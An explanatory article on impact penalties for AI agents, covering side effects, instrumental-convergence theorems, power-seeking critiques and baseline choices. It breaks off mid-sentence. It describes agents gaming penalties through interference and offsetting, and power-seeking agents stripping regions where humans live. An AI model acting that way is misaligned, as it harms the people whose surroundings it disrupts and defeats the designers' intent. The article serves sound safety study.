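# Impact penalties and the protection of what an agent does not value

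## What are side effects, and what is an impact penalty?

An impact penalty is a number that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward, and it grows with how much the agent changes the world. Researchers in AI safety proposed such penalties to guard against side effects, which are changes that an agent causes although its task did not require them and its designer did not want them. The penalties are appealing because the designer does not have to specify which things are valuable, such as vases or wall sockets. The agent loses reward for disturbing them anyway, so it has a reason to leave alone even things that its own goal gives it no reason to preserve. Most of the work on the idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical feedback.

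### A robot in a living room

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box across the living room. The *agent* is the program that chooses the robot's movements. At each time step the room is in some *state*, which is a full description of the room, including where the robot is, whether it is holding the box, and whether the vase on the floor is whole. The agent picks an *action*, such as a step to the left, and the state changes. The agent then receives a *reward*, a number that depends on what happened, say 10 when the box reaches the far wall and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

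Later rewards count for less. The designer sets a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward by γ once for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 10 counts as 9.51 if it takes five steps and as 9.32 if it takes seven. This small difference is the only part of the calculation that favours a shorter route.

The robot can also do nothing for one time step, an action researchers call the *no-op*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

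A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical object made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

### The vase and the eggs

If the shortest route runs through the vase and takes five steps, while the route around it takes seven, the best policy breaks the vase, because the reward depends only on the box. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could easily have gone around it.

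Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use "side effects" only for harms that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. A clumsy robot, unlike the one in this story, might topple the vase while it is still learning to steer. Researchers study that problem under the name of safe exploration, and better training fixes it. Better training does not fix side effects in Lindner and colleagues' sense, and may make them worse, because a better optimiser finds the shortcut sooner.

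The same robot goes into the kitchen to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, but nobody would call them a side effect, so the designer's objection can't be to irreversibility. The difference is that the robot can deliver the box without breaking the vase by taking two extra steps, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues use these examples to set the target for a penalty, which should deter the agent from breaking the vase but still let it break the eggs.

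### Why designers cannot list every bad change

The obvious remedy is to subtract reward for breaking the vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) grant that this works when someone has worried about the vase in advance. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and they doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. They write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimises such an objective might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task, such as the 0.19 units of reward in the living room. Theorems about "cheap lunches", plans in a neglected region that recover whatever resources they take to start, extend this worry to a larger scale.

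The list of forbidden changes also gets longer as agents become more capable, because each new ability lets them cause harms they could not cause when the designer wrote the previous version. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe a designer who first forbids the machine to kill anyone, then has to forbid it to imprison people, and then to reduce their happiness or perceived liberty.

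Several of these researchers compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in the kind of AI that reasons with logical formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object that someone paints blue and then moves into the garden. If a program has only the rules that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position, it can deduce that the object is now in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and another that painting it leaves its position unchanged. With M actions and N properties, the number of such rules is close to M × N, so forty actions and a thousand properties would require almost 40,000. Logicians have largely solved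 this technical version by formalising the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The designer of a reward function faces a list that grows just as fast, except that it has to cover what *ought* to stay the same. Lindner and colleagues, who credit Shah and others with the observation, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. The first part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. To write the second, the designer has to anticipate everything else that could happen. An impact penalty fills in this second part with a default much like the logicians'. It penalizes any change, so the agent should make one only if the gain in task reward outweighs the penalty.

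Amodei and colleagues support that default by arguing that side effects are likely to be negative on average, because the status quo may already reflect human preferences. People put the vase where it is, and a random rearrangement of the room will probably suit them less. They add that different tasks have similar side effects (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one general solution might serve many designers. Both points are plausible for living rooms, but neither covers every case. Amodei and colleagues concede that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a change can be neutral or positive, yet a plain penalty would still count it against the agent. The argument from human preferences is also weaker in places that no human has arranged, where the present state might be good or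 bad for whoever lives there.

### Reward minus weight times change

In the general form that Krakovna and colleagues give, the agent receives at every time step

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · d(s′; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and b is the *baseline*, the state with which the penalty compares s′. The function d is the *deviation measure*: it turns the difference between the two states into a number. The *penalty weight* λ is zero or more and sets how much a unit of change costs in units of task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues write it as β.)

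The designer's choices include the baseline, which could be the room as it was when the robot started or as it would be now had the robot done nothing. This choice matters if anything other than the robot can change the room. The designer also chooses the deviation measure, which could count altered objects or track what the agent can still do afterwards. The result depends on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either constant or always changing, depending on which properties the measure includes. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that the formula implicitly requires a model good enough to predict what the agent's actions will do, since the agent can avoid only effects it can foresee.

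The weight is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose d counts the objects the robot has permanently broken, the robot receives one penalty for each, and we ignore the small discount on that penalty. Going through the vase earns 9.5 and breaks one object, while going around it earns 9.3 and breaks none. An omelette is also worth 10, but making it takes twenty steps, which discounts its value to 8.2, and breaks three eggs. Standing still in the kitchen earns nothing and breaks nothing.

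| λ | Through the vase | Around the vase | Make the omelette | Stand still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 0 | breaks the vase, cooks |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 0 | breaks the vase, cooks |
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 0 | spares the vase, cooks |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.3 | −0.8 | 0 | spares the vase, does not cook |

Any λ between about 0.2 and 2.7 gives the behaviour that the designer wanted. The omelette does three times as much damage as the shortcut by this measure, but the robot still makes it because breaking the eggs adds 8.2 units of reward, while breaking the vase adds only 0.2. The penalty does not depend on which object people are fond of. It separates the two cases only by how much reward the agent would lose by leaving each object alone.

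The penalty stops protecting the vase once breaking it gains the robot more than the penalty takes away. If someone moves the sofa so that the way around takes seventeen steps instead of seven, avoiding the detour is worth 8.4, and a robot with λ = 1 walks through the vase again. The same happens if the designer leaves the route alone and makes the delivery worth 1,000. To prevent this kind of trade, Armstrong and Levinstein required that the task's utility have an upper bound, with a score close to the maximum not too hard to reach, while the penalty can grow without limit. An agent that already has nearly all the reward it can get has little reason to accept a larger penalty for more.

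Hard constraints are too rigid to serve as a general rule against side effects, although no reward can override them and Krakovna and colleagues allow that they work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. A robot forbidden to make the starting state unreachable cannot make the omelette, however large the reward, because it cannot put the eggs back together. A looser rule would permit some damage, and Amodei and colleagues mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. To make the omelette, the robot would need a budget of at least three broken objects. But a robot with that budget could break the vase to save two steps, because destruction within the budget carries no penalty. A budget of zero would protect the vase but forbid the omelette, so no single budget handles both. A designer who set a new budget for each task would again have to work out what each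 task should be allowed to destroy. The weighted penalty avoids this problem because it compares the damage with what is gained by causing it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of work on superintelligent machines. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and mentioned a proxy measure of human survival as one such device. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, developed a similar device and asked readers for help with the mathematics. His imaginary machine values up to a thousand paperclips and is penalized for how far the world departs from one in which a random event erased its program before it ran. Amodei and colleagues brought the problem to mainstream machine learning in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer". Armstrong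 and Levinstein's fuller treatment is dated 2015 on its title page but came out in 2017. They proposed comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, so that a machine could hardly do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied a small test world, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018, which penalizes the agent when states become harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. They loosely interpret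 λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong.

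## Why would an agent use up a region it does not care about?

Even if nothing that happens in a region can raise or lower an agent's score, the agent may use up the region's energy, metal or land because it can use them somewhere else. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved theorems about when an agent has enough reason to do this. They wanted to make precise Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's informal argument that agents with very different goals will all try to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The theorems are mainly of interest for their conditions, because a designer who wants to protect a region has to make one of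 them fail.

### Regions, resources and a final score

The model universe consists of n separate regions. At each time step, every region has a state, and the agent picks one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there, so an action in one region does not directly change another.

The regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and it can leave some idle. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. At the next step the agent has the resources returned from the regions, any new ones produced there, and those it left idle. Resources can include things other than matter or energy, such as a machine, if owning it makes further actions possible. The model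 can also represent space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has acquired and spent the right resources.

The agent's utility has one term for each region, and only the final state counts:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent stops. A plan is *optimal* if no feasible plan ends with a higher total. The agent always follows an optimal plan, but several may tie, and the model leaves open which of them it picks. It therefore matters a good deal whether a theorem is about *some* optimal plan or about *every* optimal plan.

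The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. It then acts there only to get results in other regions.

### Cheap lunches

Suppose an agent scores points for what it builds in a workshop and does not care about the meadow next door. It owns three charged batteries.

A *null action* yields no new resources, so the agent gets back from the region at most what it put in. Leaving the meadow alone is a null action, but null actions can also be harmful, such as flattening the meadow for no return.

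A *cheap lunch* is a plan in one region that may need resources to start, never leaves the agent with fewer, and yields new ones at some point. An example is a harvesting machine in the meadow that runs on one battery and, at each step, returns that battery along with a newly charged one. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start, such as picking up charged batteries lying in the grass.

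Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a plan that recovers the resources it uses, because the panels take energy to make and later collect more. Their formal definition is stricter and requires every action to return what the agent put in. A plan that runs an energy deficit for a month therefore qualifies only if one time step is long enough for the agent to recover that energy within it.

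A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle or has already assigned to the region in question. If the workshop needs two batteries, the agent can use the third to run the harvester. If the workshop needs all three, running the harvester is incompatible with the plan. The agent can still pick up the batteries in the grass, because doing so is a free lunch, and a free lunch is compatible with every plan.

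### From some optimal plan to every optimal plan

If a plan has only null actions in the meadow, replacing them with a compatible cheap lunch leaves the agent's total utility unchanged (Lemma 1). At the first step, the harvester runs on a battery that the workshop was not using, and returns it. The agent therefore starts the second step with at least the batteries it would have had under the old plan, and can carry on in the workshop exactly as before. The same is true of every later step, so the workshop ends in the same state. The meadow ends in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to the meadow.

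If the old plan was optimal, the new one must be too, which proves Theorem 1: if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal plan, then *some* optimal plan takes new resources from that region. If the region offers a free lunch, this holds whatever the agent values elsewhere. The agent might still pick an optimal plan that takes nothing from the region, but its goal gives it no reason to prefer that plan.

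Now suppose that a fourth battery would let the workshop produce something better. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve outside the meadow without taking resources from it. Theorem 2 applies if a cheap lunch in the meadow supplies what the agent needs for a result better than u, and is compatible with the plan that achieves it. Then *every* optimal plan takes new resources from the meadow. A plan with only null actions in the meadow scores at most u outside it, and the meadow contributes the same constant to every plan's score, so the plan that includes the lunch scores higher than any plan that takes nothing. The agent need not use this particular harvester or strip the meadow bare, since a single action that yields new resources satisfies the theorem.

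Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δu be the difference in utility, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states. If taking resources from the region improves the result elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan takes some. Suppose the agent can score 10 in the workshop without the meadow's resources and 14 with them. If Δu for the meadow is 3, every optimal plan takes something from it, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If Δu is 5, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent may still harvest the meadow. The harvest might lower the meadow's value by only 1 point, which would leave the agent 3 points ahead.

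### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each time step, the agent can burn up to one bit in each region, which permanently turns the bit into X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Each region i has a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and the agent's utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end. Burning requires no energy, so every bit that is not yet X is a free lunch (a net gain of energy).

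People live in region h. The agent gives h weight zero, gives all other regions positive weights, and starts with no energy. If at least m bits outside h start as 0, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one of them.

Suppose that a plan ends with two unburned bits in h. If a 0 remains outside h, the agent could have scored more by burning one of the two bits and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside h, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because flipping m zeros takes m units of energy and h supplied at most m − 2. It could have spared that bit by burning one of the two bits in h instead. If the spared bit is a 1, the score is already higher. If it is a 0, the agent can burn the second bit in h to flip it to a 1. The original plan was therefore not optimal in any of these cases.

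The "all but one" is needed because two plans can tie. Suppose each region has three bits, and the two regions outside h each have weight 1 and contain 000 and 011. The agent can burn all three bits in h and fix three of the four zeros outside, or it can burn two bits in h and one of the zeros outside, then fix the remaining three zeros. Both plans leave five 1s outside h.

If the outside regions contain 111 and 011 instead, the agent has only one 0 to fix. Every optimal plan burns a bit in h to fix it, which brings the score to six, the maximum. Burning the other two bits in h does not change the score, so only some optimal plans burn all three.

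People in h are not safe even if the agent gives their region a positive weight. If two bits in h would end as 0, the agent could burn one and turn the other into a 1, so no optimal plan leaves more than one 0 there. Inhabitants who want their three bits to read 010 will not get that outcome, however heavily the agent weights their region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think humans would probably be in this situation alongside a powerful agent whose values differ from theirs, because human preferences are complicated and the agent pushes the region towards an extreme that suits its own preferences.

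A larger weight does not always make a bit safer, either. Suppose a region with weight 1 contains a 1, regions with weights 2 and 3 each contain a 0, and no other bits are available. The agent burns the 0 in the region with weight 2 to fix the 0 in the region with weight 3, because the bit it burns is worth nothing to it as a 0. It leaves the lowest-weighted region alone. An impact penalty would instead make the agent prefer to keep the bits in h as they were, and in the Bit Universe one can calculate how heavy that penalty has to be to protect them.

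### Why not take resources elsewhere, or trade?

Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can take the energy in the human region as well as the energy elsewhere, and has a reason to do so unless extracting the energy in the human region uses more resources than it yields. They find it hard to believe that this exception applies to the Earth, where a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in biomass. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their result, includes the same condition.

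The answer is convincing for a goal that can always absorb more resources, but weaker for one that the agent can complete. In the example with one 0 left to fix, a single unit of energy from anywhere else would have been enough, and the agent would then have had no need of region h. But it would also have had no reason to stay out of h, even if entering took a lot of energy, because an agent that has finished its task has no further use for energy.

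J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent agents will tend to behave ethically. In the model, the agent trades with the inhabitants of a region as long as trade brings in more than any other way of getting their resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this a reasonable basis for cooperation with a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity. They expect it to fail once the machine can gain far more by rearranging the region and humans cannot prevent it.

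### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are about taking resources, which need not hurt anyone. A solar panel on bare rock could satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2. The damage in the Bit Universe comes from an additional rule that the agent can get energy only by permanently destroying a bit. Some real resources are like this, such as a forest burned for fuel, but others, such as sunlight on a desert, are not. How badly an indifferent agent would treat a particular place therefore depends on facts about the place that the theorems do not cover.

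The model also does not specify what the agent would lose in a conflict. Inhabitants appear only as part of the rule that determines how their region responds to the agent's actions. If they would fight back, the modeller has to write the fighting into that rule, including the agent's losses. In the Bit Universe, nobody resists, and burning a bit always works.

The agent is unrealistic in two ways that Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. First, it always finds the best plan, which would require something close to omniscience. They think that a sufficiently powerful approximate optimiser would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how, but we cannot learn from the model at what level of ability this would begin. Second, the agent exists outside its world, with no body or hardware in any region. The model can therefore represent damage to the agent, or someone switching it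 off, only through special rules, such as a rule that the agent loses all useful actions when a certain region enters a certain state.

### Do the theorems prove anything worth knowing?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He thinks the theorems add little to the case for worrying about AI, because the argument that AI threatens humanity is supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including agents that care about people.

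This is a fair objection to using the theorems to forecast what AI systems will do, because the first two theorems assume indifference rather than prove it. The objection matters less to a designer whose objective covers only part of a large environment, which is the case that worried Amodei and colleagues. Such an objective satisfies the assumption, so the theorems describe what the designer should expect.

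Theorem 3 does apply to agents that care, but Thorstad objects that trade-offs between regions are ordinary and often right. A trade-off should alarm us only if it is big enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he sees nothing in the model that makes such a trade-off likely. He is right, because Theorem 3 gives a condition under which the agent takes resources but no estimate of how often that condition holds or how much the agent would take.

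He adds that human designers choose the weight on region h and could easily make it large. The agent would then move resources into h from less favoured places. But this may not be enough, as the example of the inhabitants who wanted 010 shows. A large weight helps those inhabitants only if the utility function also describes what is good in their region, and it does nothing for a region that the designers forgot.

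Thorstad also lists remedies that he thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to rule out. Designers could put a ceiling on the agent's utility, make the agent averse to risk, or give it moral constraints that no gain can override. They could also have it multiply an act's utility by its estimate of the probability that humans would judge the act morally non-catastrophic. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not claim that remedies are impossible, and they recommend two kinds themselves. One is to avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function. They call this approach limited optimisation or domesticity, and cite Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's work on Oracle AI for it. The other is to give the agent a goal that includes the right incentives about the regions where humans live. Soares has argued elsewhere for combining the two.

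Most of Thorstad's remedies belong to one of these two kinds, so the disagreement is mainly about how difficult they are. He thinks some are simple, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares think nobody yet knows how to make one reliable. Neither side tests a remedy. The remedy based on human judgement is also limited because it protects a region only to the extent that humans would mind losing it.

A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), is mainly about a different theorem, by Alexander Turner and others, on agents that keep their options open. It also points out that a resource can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An indifferent agent in the model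 will pursue whatever is useful to it in the region, because it values nothing there that could hold it back. Theorem 3 allows for restraint in an agent that does care, since the theorem does not apply to someone who cares more about the people in the bank than about anything the money could buy.

The open question is then whether real systems care enough. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is some evidence that language models in conversation are not indifferent to people. It is weaker evidence about how they act as agents during a task, and it has little bearing on parts of the world that nobody thinks to ask about.

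Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but thinks this model assumes too much. It requires discrete regions and particular rules for how resources generate more resources, so its result can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Tarsney assumes neither. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and others as well. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the position that gives more power.

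If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every such agent strictly prefers the larger set and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power expand an agent's options in roughly this way, although he admits this involves a good deal of idealisation. So the incentive to acquire resources does not seem to be an artefact of dividing the world into regions.

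Tarsney's result also has limits. Most real choices open some possibilities while closing others, and he proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, no ranking of all positions by power can predict which one it is more likely to choose. The result is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, which the theorems do not account for. And one agent's power need not come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who suggested a topping, so every one of them has complete power over the order. His theorems support the claim that agents want resources, but concluding that they will take them from the people in region h still requires something like the conditions of Theorem 2.

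### Goals that leave something out

The same pressure appears in a model where nothing separates the things the agent values from those it ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and a human wants more of each. The human gives a robot a *proxy*, a goal that counts only some of the attributes. A constraint prevents all the attributes from being high at once, so at the limit the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

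If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would relax the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy. An omitted attribute above its floor plays much the same role as an easy gain in an ignored region.

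Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers settle for a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that each attribute has a floor of zero and that the four start at 2, 2, 6 and 6.

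| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Robot maximises the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Robot maximises the proxy but holds diversity and well-being at 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for the human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The robot may pass close to the human's best state on its way to the proxy's maximum, so the early results can look like success. The eventual loss in this example is only 1.9, because zero is not a very bad level of diversity or well-being. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Loosely, it concerns worlds in which pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In such a world, for any given level of utility, optimising the proxy ends below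 that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, no matter which attributes the proxy omits.

They also prove that if the robot must keep the omitted attributes exactly as they were, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the human. This assumes the proxy is the human's own utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, so the two functions are identical wherever those attributes have not changed. In the example, the proxy and the human's utility both rise by about 3.5.

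Holding things constant prevents the loss but does not guarantee the best result, which in this case requires diversity and well-being to fall from 6 to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome converges on the human's best state if the human regularly revises the proxy, given some further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint. At each revision, the human picks the attributes that matter most and least relative to how much of the constraint they use up. The robot then trades these against each other and leaves the others unchanged.

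All of this assumes that the robot can leave an attribute alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. They count early work on impact penalties as a first attempt. Such penalties face a problem that does not arise in their model, where nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so keeping an attribute constant is the same as leaving it alone. In a world where grass grows and people move the furniture, keeping an attribute constant can require the robot to interfere with it.

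## What should the changed world be compared with?

The simplest choice is the *starting-state baseline*, the world as the agent found it. This is sensible when only the agent can change the world. But Turner and colleagues point out that the agent would also lose reward for natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. A robot that could stop the clock would then have a reason to do so.

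*Interference* means stopping a change that the agent did not cause, in order to lower the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact test. The test removes the task reward and leaves only the penalty, so the agent has no task-related reason to act. If some policy still scores better than doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

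### The sushi restaurant

Krakovna and colleagues looked for interference in a gridworld (a small world of squares) modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can either avoid the sushi or step into the dish's square and push it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

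The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of the reward it expected from each action in each state and correcting the entries with experience. It trained for 10,000 episodes, starting with random actions, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and not exploring in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds, tuned λ separately for each penalty, and gave the agent a perfect model of what the no-op would do. They scored its behaviour with a performance function hidden from the agent, scaled so that 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the score for the unwanted behaviour. The other gridworlds in the paper have the same set-up.

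An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route, and it left the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0, because the agent took the customer's meal off the belt. Once someone has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach a state that contains it, so letting the customer eat counts as a loss. Tuning λ could not solve this, because the two routes are equally long and even a tiny penalty decides between them.

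A cruder measure called *unreachability* avoided the fault by accident. It depends only on how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. In the restaurant, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1, the maximum, and gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over the other. If the agent could still have returned to the starting state after grabbing the dish, unreachability would have rewarded interference too.

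Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a different gridworld, where a pallet is moving towards a person. An AUP agent with the starting-state baseline made a detour to block the pallet.

### The world without the agent's actions

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. In the restaurant, agents came close to the best possible score with every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline. An agent using their later method, which rewards keeping future tasks possible, took the sushi in every episode without an inaction baseline and in no episode with one.

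If nothing in the world is random, the inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. An agent that does nothing ends up in the baseline state, where the deviation is zero, and no other policy can achieve a smaller deviation.

Chance events make the comparison harder. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the accident happen in that 10% of cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the agent's world with one in which it did nothing and chance events turned out the same way. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but the researchers don't know how to do it outside a simulation.

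Lindner and colleagues describe a related difficulty with chaotic worlds, where small disturbances grow. A robot that crosses a room may change next month's weather, and if the penalty includes the weather, almost any action is a large deviation. The robot will do nothing unless the designer lowers λ, and with a low λ it may cause real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the *probabilities* of different states with and without the agent's actions, averaged over the disturbances that the agent did not cause. They take the idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, and in 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned it into a working penalty.

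### The vase that goes back on the belt

The inaction baseline also creates a new incentive for *offsetting*, in which the agent collects the reward and then undoes the task's good result to lower the penalty. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It rescues a vase, collects the reward, and then throws the vase away.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for it. A vase sits on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent may lose reward for it at every remaining step. The agent already has its 50 points, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

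Whether the agent does this depends on the deviation measure. Some versions count it as a loss if the agent needs more steps to reach a state or collect a reward, while others ask only whether it can get there at all. Some penalize only losses in what the agent can do, and others penalize gains as well. With the inaction baseline, the results were:

| Deviation measure | Do delays count? | Do gains count? | What the agent does after the rescue |
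|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | yes | – | puts the vase back |
| Unreachability | no | – | leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability | yes | no | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | no | no | leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability | no | yes | puts the vase back |
| AUP | yes | no | sometimes leaves it safe |
| AUP | yes | yes | puts the vase back |

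If gains count, the agent loses reward because it can do things with a whole vase that it could not do with a broken one. If delays count, it loses reward because it would need a few steps to get to a broken vase, whereas in the baseline world the vase is already broken. If neither counts, the agent loses no reward for the rescue, since it could still put the vase back and let it break. The mixed result for AUP surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who think the learning process had probably not converged.

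A designer can therefore keep the inaction baseline and avoid offsetting by using relative reachability without delays or gains. But this version penalizes only irreversible changes. A robot could rearrange all the furniture without losing any reward, as long as it could put everything back.

### Comparing one action at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive for offsetting. At each step, the agent compares the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between lifting it and leaving it there. At the next step, the vase stays safe even if the agent does nothing, so there is no further penalty. With this baseline, agents using any of the penalties in the table left the vase off the belt and left the sushi alone.

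According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline is appropriate if people have already arranged things as they want them. The inaction baseline is appropriate if they have set up processes, such as a conveyor belt that delivers lunch, that will keep serving them if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline also takes into account how people respond to what the agent does. If a robot moves a chair and the chair's owner then rearranges the room around it, the new arrangement becomes the standard for the robot's next action.

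Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape the penalty for delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a whole vase *onto* the belt, and it breaks two steps later. When the agent lets go, the vase is still whole, so there is no breakage to penalize. When it does break, the agent again avoids a penalty, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step.

The usual remedy is to use *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. At the moment the agent puts the vase on the belt, it runs two predictions. One starts from the world as it is after that action, and the other from the world as it would be had the agent done nothing instead:

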